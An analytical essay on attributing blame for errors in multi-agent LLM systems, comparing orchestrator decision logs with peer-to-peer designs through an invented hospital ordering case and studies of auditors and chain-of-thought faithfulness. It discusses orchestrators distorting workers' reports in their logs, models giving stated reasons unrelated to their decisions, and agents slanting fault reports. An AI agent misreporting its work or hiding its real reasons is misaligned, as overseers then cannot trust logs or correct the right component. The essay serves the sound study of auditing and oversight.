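# Attributing responsibility for errors in orchestrated and peer-to-peer agent systems

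## Orchestrated systems, peer-to-peer systems and the problem of many hands

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps to carry out a task. When several agents work on one task and the result does harm, someone has to establish which agent caused the harm and which person or organisation must answer for it. The difficulty may depend on how the agents work together. In an orchestrated system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a peer-to-peer system, agents message each other directly and no agent has authority over the rest.

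The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Political theorists have studied it in government departments for more than four decades, and a version of it arises in systems of agents. An orchestrator looks like a remedy because it gives the group a single point of control and a single set of records. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a paper on the architecture of agent networks, takes roughly this view, describing supervised hierarchies as localising responsibility and peer collaboration as harder to audit. Whether that is right depends on what the records contain and what "responsible" means.

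### How a task moves between agents

The agents discussed here run on a large language model, a neural network that acquires broad knowledge and skills by learning to predict the next word of a text. A model alone only turns a prompt into an answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent by a repeating loop in which the model plans a next step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool (a database query, say, or a purchase form), and the result comes back to the model. They use "plans" for outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them, and say they do not mean that the system has intent or moral agency.

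*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), represents one turn of the loop as h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t), where x_t is what the agent observes at step t, u_t is the action it takes, and o_t is what the tool returns. The agent adds this to its memory, m_{t+1} = ψ(m_t, h_t), and uses the updated memory to select its next action, so a wrong figure that enters at step 2 can still cause errors at step 20. The selection can also involve chance, so a second run from the same starting point may go differently. An investigator therefore cannot count on reproducing the failure by rerunning the system and needs an execution trace, the full record of every agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls in one run.

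In an orchestrated system, the orchestrator breaks the task into parts, picks a worker agent for each and sends out instructions. Each worker runs its own loop and returns a result. The orchestrator then decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop, and merges the results at the end. Every handoff, in which one agent passes a task, a result or information to another, goes through the orchestrator. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the workers generally can't see the full task, so a badly divided task affects all of them and none is well placed to notice.

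An orchestrator leaves a record largely as a by-product of its work, because it cannot assign a sub-task without writing the assignment down. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent agent runs, describes the orchestrator's messages as a compact summary of the system's intermediate states, including its assessments of progress and changes of strategy. These messages form a decision log, which is the orchestrator's own record of its plans, assignments and judgements. The log is much narrower than an execution trace because it contains what a worker reported, but not what the worker read before reporting or what it left out.

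A peer-to-peer system has no such hub. The agents divide the work among themselves, exchange drafts and objections, and reach an outcome by a rule the designers chose, such as a majority vote or letting the last agent to act decide. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe two common forms. In a collaborative swarm, the agents work toward one shared goal through frequent discussion among many agents. In a distributed task force, each agent has its own standing job, such as human resources, finance or IT support, and contacts the others only when their jobs overlap. These agents may start out without knowing which other agents exist.

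In a peer-to-peer system, no agent sees all the messages, so no decision log is created automatically. Unless the operator deliberately builds a shared log, an investigator has to collect each agent's context and messages and put them in order. An orchestrator's log reduces this problem but does not remove it. Reid and colleagues, in the 2026 report, list scattered state, where the information needed to reconstruct a run is spread across several agents' contexts, as a risk in multi-agent systems generally.

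Many real systems are hybrids. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring arrangements of agents and notes that production systems typically combine two or three. An orchestrator might give a question to a panel of reviewers who debate it as equals, or several departmental agents might interact as peers while each directs its own workers. The decision log in such a system covers only parts of the run.

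It is less clear how widely either kind is used. *InconLens* calls centralised systems one of the most widely used designs. But people from industry told Reid and colleagues, for the 2026 report, that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except in coding tools, where an orchestrator starts worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Some customer-facing systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often with the full original context and only one agent active at a time, which leaves little room for dispute over which agent did what. Responsibility is harder to attribute when several agents each contribute a judgement.

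### The hospital order case

An invented example makes the two architectures easier to compare. A hospital needs 1,000 doses of a medicine. It has 40 in stock, but an outdated record shows 400. The system therefore orders 600 doses instead of 960, leaving the hospital 360 short.

In the orchestrated version, a stock agent looks up the record and reports the figure of 400 to the orchestrator without its date. The orchestrator places the order without checking the date, although its instructions require it to do so. The system would have caught the stale figure before ordering if either the stock agent had included the date or the orchestrator had checked it.

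In the peer-to-peer version, the same outdated record leads to a proposed order for 600 doses, which three agents of equal standing review. The order goes out if at least two accept it. All three accept without checking the stock figure, and each would have accepted whatever the other two did.

The same bad record causes the same shortage in both versions. The orchestrated version leaves a decision log that shows an undated figure followed by an order, while the peer version leaves three acceptances that look alike. In both versions, blame is harder to assign than it seems because more than one agent let the error through.

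### What "who is responsible?" asks

People who ask who was responsible for the missing 360 doses may want different things. An engineer who wants to repair the system is asking for causal attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused the outcome. The hospital's lawyer may want principal attribution, which means establishing which principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) authorised what the agent did. The patients who went without the medicine want someone to explain the shortage and bear its consequences, a duty called answerability.

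In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish causal from principal attribution and show how principal attribution can fail after causal attribution has succeeded. An agent may act through an account that several principals share. It may serve several principals while nobody records which one each task was for. Or the organisation may never have linked the agent's identity to an accountable person. In the hospital, investigators could know for certain that the stock agent left out the date and still not know whether the pharmacy or the purchasing department had given it the task.

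Being answerable for an outcome also differs from causing it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, distinguishes contributing to an outcome from being required to answer for it or suffer sanctions for it. He wants the two to correspond, which implies that they sometimes don't. A hospital director may have to answer for the shortage on the day it comes to light, long before anyone has worked out which agent failed. Even a perfect execution trace, which would establish much about the causes, might not show who owes the patients an explanation.

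### Thompson's argument for personal responsibility

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the older problem of many hands its standard form. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. He held that the two usual responses, hierarchical and collective responsibility, both distort the notion of responsibility. He argued for personal responsibility instead, and spelled out why in later restatements.

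The hierarchical response blames the person at the top. According to Thompson's 2014 article, the leader then typically "takes responsibility" in a familiar ritual and suffers few consequences, and the search for the people who actually contributed often stops there. Thompson (2017) notes in *Designing Responsibility* that punishing a leader is also unfair if the leader could not have prevented the outcome.

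The collective response blames the organisation as a whole. This is attractive because an organisation can pay compensation and reform itself in ways that no single employee can. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because then all its members are equally blameworthy or all are excused, whatever each of them did. He adds that the response affects individuals anyway, since members still feel the consequences and officials still have to carry out the reforms.

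Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, argues that personal responsibility requires that a person's act or omission be a cause of the outcome and that the person not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He points out that these criteria allow one official to be more responsible than another, which the collective response does not. The causal condition starts from the but-for cause, an action without which the outcome would not have happened. Meeting this condition makes someone one of many contributors, which is far less than being responsible for the whole outcome.

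Officials often respond to the causal condition by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is often true, because staff are interchangeable. Thompson argues in the 2017 chapter that accepting this excuse would leave nobody responsible, since the first official could point to a second, who could point to a third. He therefore widens the condition, following the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, so that an action still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. He is similarly strict about ignorance, which does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee a particular mistake by a particular subordinate but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

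Despite these complications, Thompson still assigns responsibility to individuals, for two reasons. The first is fairness to those who would otherwise take the blame for others. The second is that people take care when they expect to answer for what they could reasonably see as their own doing, and sanctions aimed elsewhere are less likely to work. He concedes that even after an investigator has apportioned blame to everyone who deserves some, the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis may exceed the sum of the individual faults. *The problem of many hands*, a short teaching text from Oxford University Press, defines the problem as this remainder, the gap between what a group is responsible for and what anyone can assign to its members.

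### What carries over to software agents

The causal half of this largely carries over to software. An agent's output can be one of many conditions of a bad result, and an agent that voted for something that would have passed anyway has an excuse much like the official's. The half about ignorance and compulsion does not fit software well. The same teaching text lists four senses of "responsibility" that Hart distinguished: role, causal, capacity and liability. A stock agent can have a role and can be a cause. Capacity is roughly the ability to understand what one is doing and to control one's conduct accordingly, and it is doubtful that present agents have it in the way that blame requires, while liability requires someone who can pay or suffer a penalty.

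Thompson's point about incentives fails for a related reason. Agents' identities are transient, as Reid and colleagues observe in the 2026 report, and deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. An operator can delete the stock agent and start an identical one. An operator can also repair an agent by retraining or reconfiguring it, but that prospect does not make the agent more careful beforehand. Incentives still work on the people who build, configure and deploy agents. Fairness to people also remains a concern, because a mistaken finding against the stock agent may well wrong the company that supplied it, even if it hardly wrongs the agent.

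A faulty agent is worth identifying even if nobody can punish it, for a reason given in Thompson's 2014 article. Discussing the United States commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to judge individuals, Thompson argues that reformers have to find out who made which decision even when they don't want to punish anyone, because otherwise they cannot tell which roles to redesign. Similarly, in the hospital case, an engineer who cannot tell whether the stock agent dropped the date or never received it does not know what to fix.

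Software agents also differ from Thompson's officials in that many can run from one specification, so a flaw in it appears in all of them at once. Different models are not fully independent either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Three reviewers in a peer system may therefore act more like one reviewer than three independent ones.

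*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that no attribution mechanism exists inside a system of agents, which seems too strong. It argues that a chain of command eases the problem of many hands in human organisations and that systems of agents have no equivalent. The orchestrator has nominal authority but can see little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while the sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. Reid and colleagues consider both causal and principal attribution tractable where one organisation governs every agent and keeps adequate logs and identities, although they accept that records can be incomplete, that a decisive step can be hard to identify, and that some harms have no decisive step. Thompson would also doubt that a chain of command helps as much as the paper claims.

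The paper is more convincing about where the chain ends. A human chain of command leads to someone who can be made to explain, while a chain of agents leads to an orchestrator, which can generate text that looks like an explanation but cannot bear consequences. Reid and colleagues compare the situation to leaders answering for their staff, and want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and the guardrails around it. Finding that party means tracing authority from the software to the people behind it, which brings back the problem of many hands. The hospital's purchasing department, the firm that designed the orchestrator, the supplier of the stock agent and whoever let the stock record go out of date could each blame the others with some justification.

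## The case that a central decision log makes responsibility clear

Organisations had a partial answer to the problem of many hands long before software agents existed. A chain of command gives each post a defined job and a superior, which establishes whose job something is before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues (2026) list practices that human organisations already use to coordinate imperfect people, including keeping audit trails and separating duties so that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action. They argue that, for risks with a close human parallel, organisations can extend these practices to agents rather than invent new ones. The case for a central decision log is that an orchestrator brings a chain of command into software and keeps an audit trail as it works.

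Thompson complained that when people blame the head of a hierarchy, they often stop looking for the real contributors. A defender of the log can agree with him, because the log is meant to let an investigator trace a task from the orchestrator to the worker that received it and see what the worker returned.

### Why joint work calls for a monitor

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, gave a reason for putting someone at the centre of a group. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. The total weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it does not show how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz define team production as making an output Z from inputs X_i and X_j where ∂²Z/∂X_i∂X_j ≠ 0. This means that what a little more effort from one man adds depends on how much effort the other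 is making, so nobody can split the total into a part for each.

When the output alone does not reveal how each man works, each has a reason to slack, because he enjoys all of the rest he takes and bears only a share of the lost output. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that someone should therefore specialise in monitoring how people work.

The hospital order case has the same structure. Let d be 1 if the stock agent includes the date of the record, and let c be 1 if the orchestrator checks the date, with each 0 otherwise. The system catches the stale figure if either is 1, so the result is d + c − dc. Because of the product term, the orchestrator's check adds 1 − d to the result, which means it matters only when the date is missing. The 360 missing doses are therefore not enough to determine how much each agent contributed to the shortage unless someone or something also observed the handoff.

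As with Thompson's argument, the part about incentives does not apply to software agents, but the part about measurement does, and only that part matters for finding out what went wrong.

### What an orchestrator writes down

Magentic-One, a system from Microsoft Research, is a well-documented example. Its orchestrator directs four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). The orchestrator keeps two written records, a task ledger for the whole job and a progress ledger for the individual steps.

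Before planning, the orchestrator starts the task ledger by sorting information into facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then writes a plan in ordinary language and assigns each step to a worker. An investigator can use these categories to see whether the orchestrator was treating a figure as established or as a guess.

At every step, the orchestrator writes a new progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which worker should act next, and what instruction that worker should get. Microsoft's implementation of the design requires a short reason for each answer. If the team is looping or stuck, a counter goes up. Once the counter passes a threshold (two in the published experiments), the orchestrator stops, considers what may have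 gone wrong and revises the task ledger, so abandoned approaches also leave a record. At the end of the run, the orchestrator reviews the whole transcript and writes the final answer.

Operators have a reason to keep these ledgers even if they never expect an investigation. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose who should speak next, performance fell by 31 per cent on a set of questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The simpler version also lost its planning, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the whole drop can't be attributed to losing the ledgers. The workers also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Still, the result suggests that the log is part of how the system works, which makes operators less likely to switch it off to save money.

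### Reading the hospital's log backwards

A central decision log records an assignment, a result and an acceptance for each sub-task. The acceptance may be only the orchestrator's judgement that the team is making progress, followed by the next instruction. An investigator starts from the harm, finds the accepted result that contributed to it, and checks whether the acceptance followed the rules, whether the result fulfilled the assignment, and whether the assignment was the right one. If the result depended on an earlier one, the investigator checks that one in the same way.

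For the orchestrated version of the hospital order case, the log might look like this:

| Line | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | Make 1,000 doses of the medicine available. |
| 2 | Plan | Find the current stock, subtract it from 1,000 and order the difference. Check the date of the stock figure before ordering. |
| 3 | Assignment | To the stock agent: report the number of doses in stock and the date of the record. Reason: this agent has access to the stock record. |
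| 4 | Result | From the stock agent: 400 doses in stock. |
| 5 | Acceptance | Use 400 as the current stock. Reason: the stock agent has answered. Quantity to order: 1,000 − 400 = 600. |
| 6 | Action | Order 600 doses. Task complete. |

A later shelf count found 40 doses. The order in line 6 matches the quantity in line 5, and the subtraction is right, so the error came from the figure of 400. The orchestrator accepted that figure in line 5 without the date check required in line 2, so its acceptance was faulty. The assignment in line 3 was sound and required a date, but the stock agent left it out in line 4, so its result was also faulty.

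Six lines of the log are enough to identify two omissions, the agent responsible for each, and how to prevent them. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. In their example, an agent that books travel receives a form with the departure airport left empty and stops to ask where the traveller is starting from. A form with a required date field would have stopped the hospital's order between lines 4 and 5.

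The sample also shows why it helps to have one agent write the log. Because one agent wrote all six lines, they are in a single order, and nobody has to merge several agents' records and argue about which message came first. When workers run in parallel, this is only the order in which results reached the orchestrator, but that is the order needed to judge what information the orchestrator had when it acted. The log also gives a reason for each assignment. If the task in line 3 had gone to an agent without access to the stock record, the stated reason would help an investigator tell a bad choice of worker from bad work by a suitable one.

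The orchestrator is also a checkpoint that every result must pass before it can affect the order, so the orchestrator was responsible for catching the error, whoever made it. In the peer-to-peer version, three agents had an equal chance to catch the error, and none had a special duty to.

The last advantage is that a single party, whoever runs the orchestrator, holds the log. The hospital's lawyer therefore knows whom to ask for it and whom to hold to account if it is missing. The monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's theory of the firm is similarly the one party common to every member's contract.

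### Evidence from existing systems

*InconLens* offers some direct evidence that the orchestrator's messages are a good place to start looking. It bases its diagnosis on these summaries because the workers' traces contain a lot of low-level noise. The tool turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and marks a change of stage wherever two neighbouring messages differ enough. A developer can then line up several runs of the same task and see where they diverge.

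In the paper's case study, a developer used the tool on repeated Magentic-One runs of a task to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished. Some failed because the file-reading agent could not locate the files it needed. In others, the browsing agent repeatedly searched for prices without producing an explicit error. The runs that got further did so because the orchestrator gave up on browsing and had a script written to fetch the prices. A decision log records this kind of decision about assignments, which a worker's own trace would not explain.

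This is a single case, and the developer had helped shape the tool's design. The five developers the designers interviewed insisted on access to the raw logs for detailed diagnosis. The orchestrator's messages showed them where to look, but they wanted to see the logs before accepting an explanation.

Fourney and colleagues also used the complete log of each task. Reading the logs by hand was slow and laborious, so they had GPT-4o turn each one into a post-mortem identifying a root cause and any contributing factors. This shows that a model can produce a diagnosis from such logs, but it does not by itself show that the diagnosis is right.

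Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, hold that attribution is tractable where one organisation governs every agent. Their view is often the best authority a defender of central logs can cite. They say the organisation should log every agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs. It should also give each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, so that investigators can tell two identical workers apart, and link that identifier to a named owner.

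This gives the position only limited support. Their condition is that one *organisation* governs the agents, which could also be true of a group of peers, and the record they recommend is closer to an execution trace than to a decision log. An orchestrator only makes it more convenient to add the logging and the forms, because every handoff already goes through that one place.

Some designers have tried to make the log stricter. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a group of agents for mathematical research, gives its orchestrator a task ledger with four fields: an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending item has an owner and that every blocked item is traceable. The paper claims that these constraints stop agents from using vague prose to report progress they haven't made, and that they let people audit accountability. An owner field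 shows whose task it was, which is much of what a chain of command offers, but a task can be marked "complete" even if its owner did not do it properly.

Vendors make the broader claim more freely. Microsoft's *Agent Factory* promotes specialised agents under an orchestrator as a design that keeps responsibilities and governance clear, but Microsoft sells this approach. Its products do offer some support for the claim. The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, which reuses Magentic-One's design and prompts, shows how an operator can read the progress ledger during a run. It also describes the design's performance outside the original set of agents as untested. When Microsoft (2026) announced stable versions of this and other designs, it described everything between the goal and the answer as "the manager's call", which gives the orchestrator, as the manager, almost all authority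 over the task.

The same framework lets an operator require a person to approve or revise the plan before the agents act on it. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a related system designed to keep people involved, has the user and the orchestrator agree on the plan and asks for the user's approval again if it changes. A record of that approval may be more useful for principal attribution than any entry about the agents, because it shows a human decision. Line 1 of the hospital's log does not show who asked for the medicine. If the log named the person who approved line 2, the hospital would know whether to start with the pharmacy or the purchasing department.

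### What the position assumes

The argument holds only if the log contains the cause of the error. Line 4 shows that no date reached the orchestrator, but it doesn't show whether the stock record had no date, the database query failed to fetch it, or the stock agent left it out.

Magentic-One's ledgers have similar limits. Its agents clear their contexts each time the orchestrator revises the plan, so a worker's earlier context is lost unless the operator saved it separately. Agents also don't have to follow the plan exactly. An entry that assigns a step to a worker is therefore poor evidence that the worker carried it out as described.

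The argument also depends on the log's author reporting the cause correctly. The orchestrator wrote both line 4 and line 5, and an orchestrator can change its workers' reports when it summarises them. If it had written "400 doses in stock, record current", readers of the log would blame the stock agent for a false assurance it never gave, and the orchestrator's acceptance would look reasonable. Nothing in the other five lines would contradict either conclusion.

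Alchian and Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor in a firm. They proposed that the monitor should keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so that careless monitoring would reduce the monitor's own income. An orchestrator has no income to lose, so the accuracy of its log depends on how well the underlying model works and on whether anyone compares the log with the workers' own records.

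## The case that a central decision log misplaces blame

The hospital's log reveals two omissions but does not explain either. The argument against relying on a central log is that this is typical. The log identifies an agent to blame without explaining the failure, and that agent may not be the one that most needs fixing.

### What the orchestrator cannot see

An orchestrator has authority over work that it mostly cannot observe. Oleg Solozobov, in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes a record of what happened from a record of why an agent was authorised to act. The reasons are in prompts, context windows and chains of reasoning, which systems discard once the task ends. A decision log preserves the orchestrator's reasons, but it preserves a worker's reasons only if the worker reports them.

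This is why line 4 of the hospital's log, which records the stock figure without a date, cannot show where the date was lost. An investigator would need to know what the stock agent read before it answered, and the orchestrator never received that information.

Solozobov's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often the missing material matters. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication, using expert labels of the responsible component in 220 failed runs of three systems, including Magentic-One. The experts attributed about half of the failures to components that browse the web, gather information or edit code, and 18 to 29 per cent to orchestrators and planners. An error in a worker's web search does not appear in the decision log unless the worker mentions it.

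Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a contrasting result in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They examined failures in four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and their annotators assigned 67.7 per cent of the failures to the orchestrator. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the studies used different systems and categories. But Zhu and colleagues say their figure partly reflects how orchestrators handle other agents' mistakes. In some cases, the orchestrator noticed a worker's bad result and rearranged the task to get around it. This gave the orchestrator more to keep track of, and if it later failed to do so, the failure was counted as its own.

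The labelling rule that Chen and colleagues used can also shift blame towards the orchestrator. If a later agent had an explicit duty to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, the rule assigns the failure to that agent. In the hospital example, that would be the orchestrator, whose instructions required it to check the date. The rule is a reasonable way to enforce a duty, but an engineer who repaired only the orchestrator would still have a stock agent that drops dates.

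### An author judging its own work

Reid and colleagues recommend carrying over practices from human organisations, including separation of duties. An orchestrator that assigns the work, accepts the results and records both combines duties that an auditor would want to keep separate.

This can cause trouble even if the orchestrator has no motive to mislead anyone. If it fails to detect that a date is missing, it will not record the omission. The hospital's investigator could identify the skipped check only because the orchestrator had copied the rule into its plan in line 2. If it had summarised the plan as "find the stock and order the difference", the rule would still have applied, but the log would not have shown the breach.

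There is some evidence against the possibility that agents slant their reports to protect their own side. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents passed goods along and reported any faults. When each agent belonged to a different company, those running on GPT-4.1 mini traced a fault correctly 6.1 per cent of the time if it began in their own company and 37.2 per cent if it began elsewhere. But similar differences appeared when one company owned the whole chain and there was no rival to blame. The agents' positions in the chain explained the gap, because an agent at the faulty step sees the defect in its incoming material and suspects an earlier step.

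Solozobov's remedy is to tie an agent's account to checks that ordinary software performs. An orchestrator's log entry of "date checked" is only a claim, but if the purchasing software refuses any order without a date and records each refusal, an investigator has evidence that does not depend on the orchestrator's account.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. This weakens the case for the log, whose defenders value the orchestrator's stated reason for each choice. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

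*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers place a hint about the answer in the prompt. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. The paper also reviews work that found a model may settle on an answer early and continue to generate reasoning long afterwards. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) concludes that inspecting this reasoning text is an unreliable form of oversight, because the text may omit factors that influenced the model.

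Line 3 gives the stock agent's access to the stock record as the orchestrator's reason for choosing it. The orchestrator may instead have chosen that agent because it was first on the list. The entry would look the same either way, and an investigator who trusted it would conclude that the selection process was sound.

The problem is worse in some cases than in others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the combination of model, task and reasoning. In some of the studies in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. An orchestrator's plan may meet this condition, since the orchestrator rereads it at later steps. A one-line justification that no later step uses is less likely to meet it.

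An engineer can also test a stated reason. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a method that changes the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Here, the engineer could remove the stock agent's access to the record, tell the orchestrator about the change, and run line 3 again. If the orchestrator still chose the stock agent, access was probably not the reason.

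### When the record already names a culprit

Accurate observations can mislead a reader if a wrong conclusion is added to them, and Arslan's main experiment measures this effect. The six agents handled certification of raw materials, manufacture, inspection, freight, and intake at a distributor and a retailer. Each faulty run contained one planted defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document, at one of the first five steps. Each agent saw only the information its own software exposed and then filed a report. An agent that raised an alarm gave the type of anomaly, the step it suspected, and a free-text description. A different model, acting as auditor, read the reports and the initial documentation and named the step where it judged the defect had entered.

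Arslan had preregistered another hypothesis, that agents told they shared responsibility would become worse at raising alarms as the chain grew. Results from 345,600 requests to each of two models did not support it. The finding about named culprits comes from an exploratory follow-up.

In that follow-up, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports. The alarms, descriptions, documentation and instructions stayed the same, so a difference in the auditor's answers points to the clause. Rerunning the reports with and without the clause in a single shuffled batch gave nearly the same results. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step, depending on whether any agent had suspected it. The last column shows its score when it read the raw documentation instead of the reports.

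| Model running the agents | Had any agent suspected the true step? | Reports with suspects | Reports without suspects | Raw documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When the agents' suspicions were wrong, the auditor did much worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five steps. With GPT-4.1 mini running the agents, it chose one of their suspects in 94.4 per cent of these cases, compared with 3.4 per cent after the clause stating the suspicions was deleted. When a suspicion was correct, deleting it made the auditor less accurate.

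Arslan also measured mutual information, because two auditors can have the same accuracy for very different reasons. The defect entered at each of the five steps equally often, so an auditor that always accused step 1 would be right 20 per cent of the time while providing no information about the particular case. If T is the true step and A is the step the auditor names, the mutual information is

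I(T; A) = Σ p(t, a) log₂ [p(t, a) / (p(t) p(a))].

For the auditor that always accuses step 1, p(a) is 1 and p(t, a) equals p(t), so every term is zero. A perfect auditor would score log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The real auditor was right 26.0 per cent of the time when it read the GPT-4.1 mini agents' reports, but scored only 0.065 bits. With raw documentation, it was right 63.9 per cent of the time and scored 1.073 bits. These agents had blamed step 1 in 95 per cent of the cases with a missing document, wherever the defect was. For the Claude agents, the auditor's accuracy was almost identical from reports and from raw documentation, at about 63 per cent, but it scored 0.809 bits from the reports and 1.057 from the documentation.

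Whether to delete the suspects depends on how often they are wrong. For the Claude agents, deletion raised accuracy by 26.7 points when the suspects were wrong and lowered it by 9.0 when they were right, so the gains and losses cancel out when the suspects are wrong about a quarter of the time. They were wrong in about 27 per cent of cases, so overall accuracy barely changed.

The auditor was also poor at rejecting false alarms. It accused nobody in 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm, but when an agent raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6 per cent with Claude agents. It mostly repeated accusations already in the record.

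The effect persisted with stronger auditors. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, deleting wrong suspicions raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, it raised accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points, and deleting correct suspicions did not clearly lower it.

Both settings are artificial, and neither tests an orchestrator's log. The accusations came from several agents, while a decision log has one author. But a log can also mix observations with conclusions. If the hospital's orchestrator added a seventh line blaming the stock agent for the shortage, a model reviewing the log might well repeat that conclusion and overlook the check the orchestrator skipped. Arslan suggests storing conclusions in a separate field, so an operator can withhold them from the auditor when they are unreliable.

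### Whether people blame the one who directs

Human readers have their own habits in assigning blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied what happens when someone delegates an unfair decision. They put students in groups of four, with one player A, one player B and two players C, and gave each group 20 points worth real money. A could split the points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one for each C. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one randomly chosen C could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

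When A chose the unfair split directly, the Cs took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the Cs took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Most of the punishment then fell on B, although A could have guaranteed a fair result.

The A players acted as if they expected this. The share who delegated was 17 per cent in a version without punishment and 56 per cent with it. Delegating also earned the most, with an expected 5.93 points compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When other groups played ten rounds, the pattern of punishment stayed stable and delegation became more common.

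This suggests that readers of a decision log would blame the stock agent and be lenient toward the orchestrator that gave it the job. The comparison holds only for the assignment in line 3, because Player A had no further say after delegating, whereas the orchestrator received the figure, had a duty to check it and then placed the order.

Bartling and Fischbacher measure a player's responsibility by that player's share of the total increase in the probability of the unfair outcome. This predicted punishment better than their measures of how unequal the outcome was or how unkind the player's action was. By that measure, assigning the task to the stock agent would add little to the orchestrator's responsibility, but accepting an undated figure might add a lot.

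The Cs were also in a different position from someone reviewing a log. They had lost money through a deliberate, selfish choice, and they knew who had made it. A reviewer is usually trying to explain a mistake from incomplete records, and a worker agent has nothing to gain from an unfair result. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die. When the die produced the unfair split, the Cs took 2.98 points from A, which was more than twice what they took from A when B chose it, but less than the 4.64 points they took when A chose it. People who think of a worker agent as a tool may therefore blame whoever delegated to it more than people who think of it as a colleague would.

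None of this shows how a language model would divide blame between an orchestrator and a worker. Arslan's results show that a model may adopt an accusation already in the record, which is a different bias. A direct test would keep the mistake and the evidence the same and change only which agent was labeled the orchestrator.

### The defender's reply

A defender of central logging can answer that these faults arise because the log records too little, and that the operator should keep the full execution trace. Chen and colleagues recorded full traces with middleware, software that sits between the agents and their language models. It captured each request, response and later tool interaction without changes to the agents. Automated diagnosis was more accurate with the complete traces than with the agents' outputs alone.

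This answers the objection about limited visibility when one organisation runs every agent. The hospital could see whether the database returned a date and whether the stock agent left it out. The answer is weaker when a worker agent is a commercial service. Solozobov points out that an orchestrator cannot force a supplier's system to reveal its internal steps, so the hospital's trace might contain only the request it sent and the answer it received.

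A full trace also largely answers the objection that the orchestrator writes its own record, as long as separate software does the recording, because an investigator can compare the orchestrator's summary with the message the worker actually sent. But a reviewer who starts with the orchestrator's verdict and looks at the trace only for confirmation could repeat the mistake of Arslan's auditor.

A longer trace does not answer the objection about stated reasons, because recording the model's explanations in full does not make them more faithful. Rerunning a step does help, and Chen and colleagues could do this with the systems in their study. The hospital's engineers could add the old date to line 4 and run the orchestrator's next step many times, since the result may vary by chance. They would learn how reliably the orchestrator detects an old date, whatever reason it gives for its choice.

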